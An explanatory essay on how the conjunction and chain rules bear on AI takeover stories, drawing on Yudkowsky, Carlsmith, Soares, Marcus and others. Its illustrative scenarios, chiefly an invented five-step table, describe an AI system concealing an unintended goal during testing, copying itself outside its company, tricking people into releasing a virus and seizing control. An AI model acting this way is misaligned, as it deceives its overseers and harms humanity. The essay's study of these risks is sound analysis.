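# Burdensome details in AI takeover stories: when a concrete scenario persuades and what it costs in probability

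## Why a concrete takeover story is less probable than the claim it illustrates

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems would end human control of the world. Novelists and film-makers have told stories about this for generations, and some AI researchers now regard it as a practical danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) summarizes their usual reasoning. If AI progress speeds up enough, AI systems will be able to outsmart people, and their combined thinking will far exceed humanity's. Many of these systems will act as though they have goals. Where those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer a world they fully control, and may disempower the people trying to control them.

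People could survive a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation beyond repair, and permanent disempowerment, which could leave people alive and even prosperous but with no realistic way of regaining influence. Accounts also differ about speed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts the conventional picture, in which AI systems seize control rapidly, with newer accounts in which human influence declines over years as institutions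 come to rely on AI.

Anyone who warns of an AI takeover is soon asked how it would happen. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that the company and its rival OpenAI were racing to build technologies that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling future AI systems, put the risk of extinction within ten years at over 10%. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that many people responded by asking how that could happen, and why anyone who believed it would build the technology.

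Sceptics have a reason to ask for specifics. Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), compared the extinction forecasts with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. Readers can judge Musk's claim partly by whether his company has a working vehicle for the trip, a lander or a base, and it has none of these. A bare forecast that AI will kill everyone offers much less to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof. Coxon conceded some of this when he wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), that he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

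Specific answers also draw objections. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development, told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that an AI might not need to trick anyone and could synthesise its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replied that biology does not work that way, because the sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly all have to be right, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing fail. He said such an attempt would more likely fail, since otherwise drug design would be very easy.

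Xing's objection, if sound, counts only against a takeover by virus. That is one takeover story, meaning a narrative of particular events by which AI systems end human control of the world. The objection leaves open the general claim that a takeover happens by some route, since every takeover story is one way that claim could be true.

Many people who accept the general claim do not commit to a particular story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members think it is impossible to predict precisely what would happen after a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, escaped human control. They still tend to forecast that human civilisation would not survive. This position is consistent, though a sceptic may find it evasive. It follows from a simple theorem that a person can be more confident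 of an outcome than of any one route to it.

### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule is the theorem that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Suppose a friend is coming to dinner, and you could predict either that she will arrive late or that she will arrive late because her train broke down. Over a hundred such dinners, every evening when a broken train delays her is also an evening when she is late, so there must be at least as many late evenings as broken-train evenings. There will be more if anything else ever delays her, such as a long meeting or a wrong turn. Yet the second prediction can easily sound better informed because it includes a cause.

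A takeover story describes one way the general claim could come true, just as a broken train is one way to arrive late. The claim would be true if an AI took over by releasing a virus, but also if it instead used money, persuasion, a cyberattack or some means that nobody has yet described. The general claim is more probable than the virus story because its probability includes all these other routes.

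The rule implies only that a story is no more probable than the general claim it contains. It doesn't give a probability for either, so the general claim may still be very improbable. Some details also lower the probability more than others, and some don't lower it at all. If the friend always arrives hungry, then "late and hungry" is exactly as probable as "late". A detailed story about one event can even be far more probable than a vague forecast of a different event, because the rule doesn't compare a story with claims it doesn't contain.

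### Yudkowsky's warning about added detail

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, turned the rule into advice for people who read and write about the future. He argued that an added detail can make a scenario sound more plausible even as it makes the scenario less probable. The essay opens with a line from Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Mikado*, in which a character defends invented details as a way to lend credibility to "an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

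Yudkowsky's evidence came from psychology, chiefly from experiments in which people judged predictions about Ronald Reagan's welfare policy and a Russian invasion of Poland. They rated a detailed prediction as more probable than a simpler one it contained, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky adopted the explanation that people judge how typical an event sounds instead of how probable it is. On this account, they average the typicality of the claims, so adding a likely claim to an unlikely one makes the whole seem more probable when it should seem less so. None of this research concerned AI. Yudkowsky tentatively extended it to futurists, writing that if people judge this way, then "hypothetically speaking" one might expect to find futurists producing long, detailed and persuasive histories of the future, and readers believing them.

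The essay also describes how listeners can treat evidence for one part of a story as if it supported the whole. Yudkowsky recalls talking to someone mesmerised by a futurist's theory that universes replicate through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do so. If an advocate of such a theory offers evidence that universes replicate, a listener who hears the theory as one story credits all of it, though the evidence supports only the replication. Yudkowsky replied that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than for this elaborate one, and by his account the person he was talking to saw the point at once.

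The same slippage is easy to imagine with a takeover story. Evidence that AI systems can break into computer networks supports a chapter about hacking, but it does not make the later chapter about the virus more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki build their analysis of AI catastrophe around this difficulty. They decline to offer one detailed account of humanity's destruction and ask for separate explanations of how a failure starts, how it spreads, why safeguards do not stop it and why nobody can recover afterwards. They warn that evidence for one of these steps does not automatically support the whole pathway.

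Yudkowsky doubted that learning about the fallacy would stop people from committing it. A person who sees the long and short predictions side by side may notice the error, but many of the experimental subjects saw only one, as readers of a takeover story usually do. He therefore recommended a habit that doesn't require the comparison. Readers should be wary of the word "and", feel each added detail as a burden on the story, and ask of each one separately, "How do we know this detail?"

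Yudkowsky's own illustration was a story about humanity's descent into nanotechnological war, in which China refuses to abide by an international arms control agreement and an arms race follows. He asked how the storyteller knows that it will be China. The storyteller may have an answer, but if not, naming the country makes the story more vivid and less probable, because it rules out every version in which some other country refuses.

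Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* also suggests that forecasters judging whether the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations might have done better if they had tried to think of possible reasons. The bare statement sounds like a suspension for no reason, but it covers a suspension for any reason. Similarly, "AI systems take over" names no mechanism, so a listener can easily hear it as a takeover by no means and dismiss it, even though it covers a takeover by any means. A story may then help by bringing to mind a route the listener had overlooked.

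Yudkowsky made much of this argument a year earlier in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a mailing-list message that included part of a book chapter on biases in thinking about global risks. The chapter uses the China example to suggest that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent nanotechnological warfare by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, even though the defence, being less specific, would be more useful. It also applies the argument to reassurances. Someone might say that nanotechnological war is no worry because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading, and keep doing so until a perfect shield exists. This is also a detailed story, and the safety it promises fails if any one part fails. A sceptic's detailed account of how humanity will keep control of AI carries the same burden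 as a detailed takeover story.

Later in the message, Yudkowsky criticised a real book, *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, for containing "far, far too many details to be true". He added that, to support this criticism, he ought to pick a particular detail and argue at length that it is wrong, since otherwise one could say the same about a detailed physics textbook. A textbook makes thousands of claims, and readers rightly trust most of them because there is evidence for each. A burdensome detail, then, is one that lowers a story's probability and has no evidence of its own, so length and precision alone are not grounds for rejecting a story. Evidence for the particulars of takeover stories is hard to come by, because they concern events that have not happened and machines that do not yet exist.

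### Nanotechnology and the author of the warning

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom with molecule-sized tools. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. In ordinary chemistry, molecules react when they happen to meet. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler explained that arrays of nanoscale devices would instead guide reactive molecules into position. They would turn common elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon into a very wide range of products, with every atom in its intended place. Some versions of the idea include machines that build copies of themselves. Scientists disagree about how much of this is achievable. Laboratory work has achieved an early form of controlled construction with atoms but is still very far from a factory. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis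 of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports placing two-atom units of carbon at chosen sites on a silicon surface and joining such units into short chains.

Yudkowsky, who had used nanotechnological war as an example of unsupported detail, also became known for a detailed takeover story in which the AI wins by using nanotechnology. In it, an AI learns to design proteins, gets laboratories to make them to order, and then goes on to build its own machines. In the 2013 LessWrong post *For FAI*, a materials scientist writing as leplen complained that people were adding nanotechnology to AI to make the future sound more plausible. leplen called this practice "burdensome details", which was Yudkowsky's own phrase. leplen did not doubt the general claim, and thought that an AI smarter than humans could take control of the Earth by manipulating people and rigging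 elections.

One commenter replied to *For FAI* that nanotechnology was only an example. An AI might invent any of a dozen powerful technologies, the commenter argued, and there was a high chance that at least one of them would work. If Yudkowsky meant the story that way, the conjunction rule doesn't lower the probability of his general claim, which never depended on nanotechnology. But leplen's complaint was largely about credibility. A physicist who hears about the nanotechnology first and finds it absurd may stop listening before learning that it was only an example. Other listeners may need such an example before they can take the general claim seriously.

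Whether a takeover story is a good answer to the sceptic therefore depends on how its details affect both its probability and its persuasiveness, since a detail can make the story more persuasive but less probable.

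## How much probability each added detail costs

Under the conjunction rule, an added detail cannot make a story more probable, but the rule doesn't determine how much less probable the story becomes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system escapes from its developer's computers, and a 20% chance that it makes a virus if it does escape. She then puts the chance of both happening at 8%. This follows the conjunction rule, because 8% is less than 10%. But her first two estimates imply a chance of 2% (20% of 10%), so her figure is four times as high as it should be.

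This kind of mistake is common. In their 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman reviewed earlier research and reported that people generally overestimate the chance that two things will both happen, compared with the result of multiplying the two probabilities.

### The chain rule

The correct calculation is called the chain rule. For a story made of events A1 to An, it is:

P(A1 and A2 and ... and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × ... × P(An given all the earlier events)

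Here P means "the probability of", and "given" means "supposing that this has happened". You start with the chance of the first event, multiply by the chance of the second supposing the first has happened, and carry on to the end of the story. The chance of an event supposing that others have happened is its conditional probability. Each added detail multiplies the story's probability by the detail's conditional probability, so a detail at 50% halves it and one at 99% hardly changes it. If the rest of the story already implies the detail, its conditional probability is 100% and adding it doesn't lower the story's probability, as with "hungry" for the friend who always arrives hungry.

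How much a detail lowers a story's probability also depends on what else is in the story. A blackout across a large city is unlikely on any particular day, so adding one would make most stories much less probable. But it may barely lower the probability of a story in which an AI system has just attacked the power grid.

The table below applies the rule to an invented takeover story. The percentages are illustrative and are not estimates of anything.

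| Step of the story | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds an AI system that outperforms its own researchers | 80% | 80% |
| The system acquires a goal that its developers did not intend | 80% | 64% |
| It conceals that goal during testing | 80% | 51% |
| It copies itself to computers outside the company | 80% | 41% |
| It uses those copies to end human control of the world | 80% | 33% |

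If a takeover story has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33% chance of coming true. A story with ten steps at 90% each has about a 35% chance, so counting the details is a poor way to judge how probable a story is.

Dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't by itself lower its probability either. Say the system has an 80% chance of copying itself to outside computers, which requires gaining access to them first. If it has about an 89% chance of gaining access, and about an 89% chance of copying itself once it has access, the chance of both is still about 80%. A sceptic who gave each half 80% would get 64% for the pair, lowering their estimate without having found anything wrong with the story.

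### Bits of improbability

Measuring improbability in bits lets us add instead of multiplying probabilities, which some people find easier. Each bit stands for one halving of the probability, so a claim with a 1 in 4 chance has two bits of improbability and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance has four. A claim with probability P has −log₂ P bits.

Yudkowsky used this measure, which he called "absurdity", in *Burdensome Details*. He returned to the prediction that Ronald Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments. He gave the cuts one bit, because Reagan might or might not make them, and support for unwed mothers four bits, because it seemed very unlikely. The total is five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance. Averaging the two numbers instead gives two and a half bits, or about an 18% chance. That would make the combined prediction nearly three times as probable as support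 for unwed mothers alone, which has a 1 in 16 chance.

Yudkowsky's sum is correct as long as the cuts to local government funding still add one bit of improbability once we suppose that Reagan supports unwed mothers. But he might have agreed to that support only as part of a bargain that included the cuts. The support would then imply the cuts, so the cuts would add no bits and the total would be four bits.

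Yudkowsky also wrote in the essay that, as a rough penalty for the added detail, the forecasters who judged a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break should have cut their probability by a factor of at least four, or two bits. He took that figure from one experiment, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every added detail. Each step of the invented story above lowers the probability by about a third of a bit, and all five together lower it by about 1.6 bits.

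### Coarsening a detail

Suppose the writer of the invented story now names the company Alder, and that Alder is one of four companies equally likely to build the system. The name has a conditional probability of 25%, equivalent to two bits, so adding it lowers the story's probability from 33% to about 8%. Changing "Alder" back to "some company" returns the probability to 33%. This is coarsening, which means replacing a detail with a broader one that includes it. The broader version is more probable because it also covers the cases where one of Alder's three rivals builds the system.

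Replacing "Alder" with "some company" recovers this much probability only if the rest of the story would go the same way at the other companies. If Alder's rivals all tested their systems so thoroughly that no system could conceal its goal, the story would work only at Alder, and the change would recover almost nothing. The writer would then have a reason to keep the name and explain what is different about Alder.

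AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a race to build ever more capable AI systems and has a darker ending in which humanity dies out. Its leading company, OpenBrain, is fictional. According to *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented it to avoid targeting a specific company. Most readers will take OpenBrain to mean whichever company is in the lead, so the name barely lowers the story's probability, although taken literally it would reduce that probability to zero.

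At the opposite extreme, a writer could specify everything. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note for a workshop on forecasting, considers this case using a forecast of two quantities, such as how much electricity Americans buy and what they pay for it. A forecast that gives exact values for both at every moment is a single line running into the future. The chance that events follow that line exactly is zero, because infinitely many other lines lie very close to it. A region around the line, such as "sales between these two levels and prices between those two", can have a probability above zero. The note applies this reasoning to the emissions scenarios used in international climate assessments, whose developers had argued that they could not attach probabilities to them. According to the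 note, the zero probability of an exact path was the only strictly correct argument for refusing, and the developers had apparently never made it.

A takeover story told in words leaves almost everything open, so it is never as exact as a line on a graph. But the more details a writer adds, the closer the story's probability gets to zero. The same would be true of an account of the coming decade written today that turned out to be perfectly accurate, so a tiny probability for a very detailed story doesn't show that the writer has misjudged how the world works.

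Coarsening a statement makes it less informative. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the second is more likely to prove right. They compared this with seeing something move in the dark, where "dog" is a sensible guess, "beagle" would be rash and "animal" too cautious. A writer who coarsened every detail of a takeover story would be left with the general claim, which is the most probable version but doesn't explain how a takeover would happen.

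### What follows from a low figure

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated the probability of AI 2027's darker ending, in which contented human-like creatures replace humanity within a decade. He supposed that it depended on eight unlikely developments and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered very generous. For simplicity, he assumed that they were independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely. Multiplying the eight chances gives about 4 in 100 billion, and Marcus concluded that the chance of this ending was "indistinguishable from zero".

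This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. In AI 2027 the early AI systems help to build the later ones, so if the early steps happened on time, the later steps would become more likely. If the first step keeps its 5% chance but each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the steps before it have happened, the story has a probability of 1 in 2,560, about ten million times Marcus's figure. These percentages are as invented as his, but with either set, Marcus was right that a scenario with so many uncertain steps will almost certainly not happen as written.

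The probability of one takeover story is only a minimum for the probability of an AI takeover by any route, so an improbable story doesn't show that takeover is unlikely. If a story had a probability of 33%, the probability of takeover would be at least 33%. A story at 4 in 100 billion sets almost no limit, since the probability of takeover could still be 1% or 60%. To show that it is low, a critic would have to add up the probabilities of the other routes as well, or find an unlikely step that every route requires.

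Marcus's essay contains arguments of both kinds. He points out that if one development is late, everything after it in AI 2027 moves back. This counts against the story's dates, but the general claim would still be true if a takeover happened decades later. He also writes that AI systems might never go rogue and completely escape human control. That objection bears on the general claim, because a takeover requires them to do so. But it needs its own evidence, and multiplying the probability that AI systems go rogue by the probabilities of seven other developments doesn't strengthen it.

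Whether such an improbable story is a good guide to the general claim depends on how the other routes differ from it and on what the reader wants to decide. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that American officials were preparing for specific attacks of the sort seen in films. He argued that this "only works if we guess right". If a government spends billions defending subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. For someone deciding where to post guards, a story about a subway bombing is a poor guide, because guards in a station cannot protect a bus.

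Schneier wanted governments to spend more on finding terrorists, cutting off their funding and responding to emergencies, all of which help whatever the target is. A person planning these measures could learn a good deal from the subway story even if it was very unlikely, since people who bomb buses also need money and their victims also need ambulances. Similarly, a takeover story in which an AI system copies itself out of a company and then releases a virus could be a good guide for someone deciding whether to stop AI systems from copying themselves, if most other routes to takeover also begin that way. The same story would be a poor guide for judging whether vaccines would be enough to keep humanity safe, because other routes need no virus.

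### When a story should change the reader's mind

Some readers finish a takeover story thinking the general claim is more probable than they had supposed, which can be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible. Writers who offer lower-bound examples, stories meant to show the least that a superintelligence could do, are using scenarios to show feasibility.

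Suppose a reader can think of only one way for AI systems to take over, which is by breaking into military computer networks. She gives this a 1% chance and "no takeover" the other 99%. Then she reads a story in which an AI system uses a virus, which had never occurred to her. The story gives her a new possibility to consider, but doesn't show that it will happen. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a formal study of how beliefs should change, treats becoming aware of a possibility and then learning that it is true as separate steps.

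Reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) attributes to Karni and Vierø, is a proposed rule for adjusting probabilities after becoming aware of a new possibility. The possibilities a person had already considered keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Suppose our reader considers the virus route and gives it a 2% chance. The remaining 98% is then split between the network route and no takeover in the old ratio of 1 to 99, which gives about 1% and 97%. Her probability for the general claim has risen from 1% to about 3%. The rule doesn't determine the 2% for the virus route, which has to come from evidence about viruses, including objections like Eric Xing's that biology does not work that way.

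A more cautious reader might have allowed for surprises beforehand. In the method *Unforeseen Evidence* describes, a person reserves some probability for "that which is not yet understood" and divides it up as discoveries arrive. Say this reader began with 1% for the network route and 3% for routes she hadn't thought of. When she reads about the virus, she can move 2% from the reserve to it and keep the other 1%. Her total for the general claim stays at 4%. So a new route should raise a reader's belief in the general claim only if she had left too little room for routes she didn't know about.

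Both readers now put the virus story at 2% and the general claim higher, as the conjunction rule requires. A reader would commit the conjunction fallacy if she gave the virus story 2% and left the general claim at 1%. She may have learned something from the story, but she hasn't applied it to the general claim.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern when they asked students about a secretive businessman under police investigation. Some students judged how likely it was that he had killed one of his employees, and others how likely it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The students ranked the killing as more likely when it came with this motive, although he could have killed for some other reason, such as revenge. Because different students judged the two statements, no student necessarily contradicted themselves. The motive gave those who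 read it a reason for murder that the others may not have thought of. But it is just as good a reason to believe the shorter statement, so a student who saw both statements should have raised their estimates of both.

In problems like this one, a motive tended to have this effect when it was a reasonable explanation, seemed fairly likely on its own and did not come to mind unprompted. The last condition also matters for takeover stories. A reader who already knows about the virus route learns no new route to takeover from another story that names the virus and sets its release in Chicago.

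## Whether the case for AI catastrophe needs many things to go wrong or only one

Writers accused of burdensome detail can reply that their story is only one of many ways an AI takeover could happen, as a commenter on *For FAI* did for the nanotechnology story. This is a disjunctive argument, whose conclusion follows if any one of several conditions holds. Sceptics tend to answer with a conjunctive argument, whose conclusion needs every one of several conditions to hold. They think a takeover is unlikely because it requires a whole series of things to go wrong.

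### Many routes with one premise in common

Suppose that AI systems have ten possible routes to a takeover, and that each would work with a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the routes are independent of one another. A takeover then fails only if all ten routes fail. Each fails with a probability of 80%, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. The chance that at least one works is the remaining 89%. For routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

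P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

Mathematicians shorten the right-hand side to 1 − ∏(1 − p), where ∏ means "multiply together".

But all ten routes require an AI system that is capable of a takeover and inclined to attempt one. Suppose this shared premise has a probability of 30% and each route's 20% chance applies only if it is true. The chance of a takeover is then 30% of 89%, or about 27%. A story about one particular route requires both the premise and that route, so its probability is 30% of 20%, or 6%. A sceptic would therefore be right to find the virus story improbable, but the general claim is more than four times as probable.

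Putting ten stories at 6% each into the formula gives a 46% chance of takeover. That is impossible, because takeover requires the premise, which has a probability of only 30%. The formula assumes the stories are independent, but they all fail if nobody builds such a system.

Adding more routes also soon makes little difference to the total. Going from ten routes to twenty raises it from 27% to just under 30%, whereas doubling the probability of the premise doubles it to 54%. A longer list of routes should therefore do little to persuade a sceptic who doubts the premise.

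The routes may depend on one another in other ways too. Suppose governments are equally likely to be alert or not, and each route has a 5% chance of working if they are and a 35% chance if they aren't. Each route still has a 20% chance on average, but the total probability falls from 27% to 21%. If the routes always worked or failed together, the total would be 6%, the same as for a single story. Ten ways of breaking into a computer network might almost always work or fail together if one security measure would block them all.

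### Soares's argument that safety is the narrow target

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a different disjunctive argument, which lists ways humanity's precautions could fail instead of ways an AI could attack. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022, posted as So8res), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. People kept telling Soares that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a small target, catastrophe. He answered that safety is the small target and that most possible outcomes are ruinous.

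His post lists what has to go right in three areas:

- There has to be some way of using an AGI to prevent disaster, and a leading organisation has to know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out.
- Researchers have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They have to foresee every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it, and do much of the work without an actual AGI to study.
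- The organisation that builds the AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

If humanity needs all of these conditions to be met to survive, a single failure is enough for catastrophe. With ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, humanity would survive about one time in a thousand.

Soares does not make that calculation, because he accepts that his conditions are correlated. A world competent enough to meet one would probably be competent enough to meet others. If there were a 10% chance that humanity became competent enough to meet them all, its chance of survival would be at least 10%, however many conditions he listed. He also allows that some successes could make up for failures elsewhere. For example, a very good technical solution could compensate for a badly run team.

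Soares's pessimism therefore rests largely on his judgement that humanity is not competent enough. His main evidence is the American government's response to Covid-19, in which he says it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. The pandemic is mixed evidence, since the response to it also produced effective vaccines within a year. Soares writes that his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. Someone who expects that improvement could agree that every condition on the list is necessary and still expect humanity to survive.

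*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares, objects that any event can be described as either a conjunction or a disjunction. If survival requires A, B and C, then ruin requires only that one of them fails. Neither description shows how probable ruin is. If survival required ten independent conditions, each 99% likely, humanity would still have about a 90% chance of surviving. According to the reply, several of Soares's conditions are very likely once the others hold. For example, it puts the probability that there is some workable way to use an AGI to prevent disaster above 95%.

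A commenter called titotal pointed out that a failure of alignment leads to ruin only if the AI can then defeat humanity, which Soares treats as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. titotal added that an AI might do things nobody wanted without causing extinction. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that humans are poor at science because evolution never selected them for it, so an AI has a lot of room to do better. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed 2,500 years of human learning in about 72 hours. Bensinger acknowledged that this did not prove the same would happen in the physical sciences. Go is a favourable case because a program can play millions of games quickly, whereas many experiments are slow.

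*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives a disjunctive argument for part of this missing step. An AI that does science might outperform people because it is faster, better at mathematics or able to run on more computers, and any one of these advantages could be enough. This supports the claim that such an AI would be a better scientist than any human, but being one would not be enough to defeat humanity.

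Another objection to disjunctive arguments is that a condition may look sufficient by itself only because a chain of assumptions behind it is left unstated. One example is the claim that humanity is doomed if it has less than twenty years to prepare for AGI. For the lack of time to be enough on its own, doom must be likely even if alignment is fairly easy and competent people are working on it. The claim therefore assumes that these people would fail for nearly twenty years, that the resulting AI systems would not care whether humans survived, and that the systems would seek power on a vast scale instead of pursuing modest goals. The first assumption is the most doubtful. Someone who believes that only two years remain can drop it, since even competent people might fail in that time, but still needs the other two assumptions.

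### Estimates that multiply stages

Many estimates of AI risk set out the chain openly and give each stage a number. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this for existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

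1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would let them do.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
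4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the first premise 65%, the second 80% and the third 40%, which multiply to about 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, which implies roughly a one in four chance that the last three premises are all true if the first three are. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

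These premises are much broader than the steps of a takeover story. Carlsmith does not name a company or a weapon, and the fifth premise would be true whether the AI systems used a virus, money or something nobody has thought of. That is partly why his six premises give a probability of 5%, while Gary Marcus's eight steps for AI 2027 gave a probability close to zero.

The premises still leave out some catastrophes. Carlsmith notes that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and that less sophisticated systems might seek power. His figure is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes of this kind before 2070. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that he did not think the omitted scenarios made up more than about half of the risk. If so, including them would at most roughly double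 his estimate. Changing the premises' probabilities within the range he found reasonable makes a far bigger difference, moving the result from about 0.1% to about 40%.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that Carlsmith's framing may push readers towards estimates that are too low. Carlsmith asks what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Eli would rather ask what must happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The probabilities of these two outcomes need not add up to one, because humanity could avoid catastrophe until 2070 and still be in danger. But for the risk of catastrophe by a fixed date, anyone whose probabilities are consistent should get the same estimate by listing what must go wrong as by listing what must go right. Carlsmith tried to check his own consistency by restating his argument with fewer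 premises and in terms of things going well, and adjusting his numbers until they agreed.

Multiplying stages can also give a much lower figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They gave these probabilities, each conditional on the steps above it:

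| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
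| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives 0.4%. The running-cost step lowers the product more than any other, but even if that step were certain, the product would be only 2.5%. To reach 10%, a reader would have to assign the steps an average probability of about 79%.

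The chance of a takeover could be higher than this figure. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, an AI that attacked humanity with viruses or tiny robots would have to succeed only once, so it would hardly matter whether it cost more than $25 an hour. Their estimate would apply more directly to a takeover that depended on AI systems doing most of the world's work.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

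Yudkowsky thinks people should not make estimates in this way at all. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes how someone can get a tiny probability for almost any event by dividing it into stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. He had earlier called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". It misuses the kind of advice he gave in *Burdensome Details*, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that it may be especially persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy.

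Yudkowsky's example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, gave him at best a 50% chance at each and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures he should then have had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast might have been reasonable in 2015, but objects that Silver did not account for how much four successes would reveal about Trump's strength.

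Yudkowsky thinks that estimates like Silver's usually go wrong in three ways. People forget to assume, or only half assume, that the earlier stages have happened, so they set the conditional probabilities too low. They leave out alternative routes that would skip some of the stages. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the result, and a motivated sceptic can always add more. To match the markets in March, a forecaster would have had to give the last two stages something like 90% and 80%, which might have sounded overconfident to anyone who couldn't check the markets.

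In the post, Yudkowsky is harshest about Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. One commenter explained how such an estimate could go wrong. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly every later stage more probable too. Making that adjustment for some thirty stages is hard even for someone who knows it is necessary. Kaufman, who writes as jefftk, granted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method, but other commenters thought Yudkowsky had not shown any mistake in Kaufman's figures.

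They also objected to the word "fallacy". By the chain rule, multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, however many there are. A forecaster who estimates each stage on the explicit assumption that the earlier ones happened, as Carlsmith, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders all did, has not made a formal error. A critic has to show that a particular number is too low or that a route is missing. One commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

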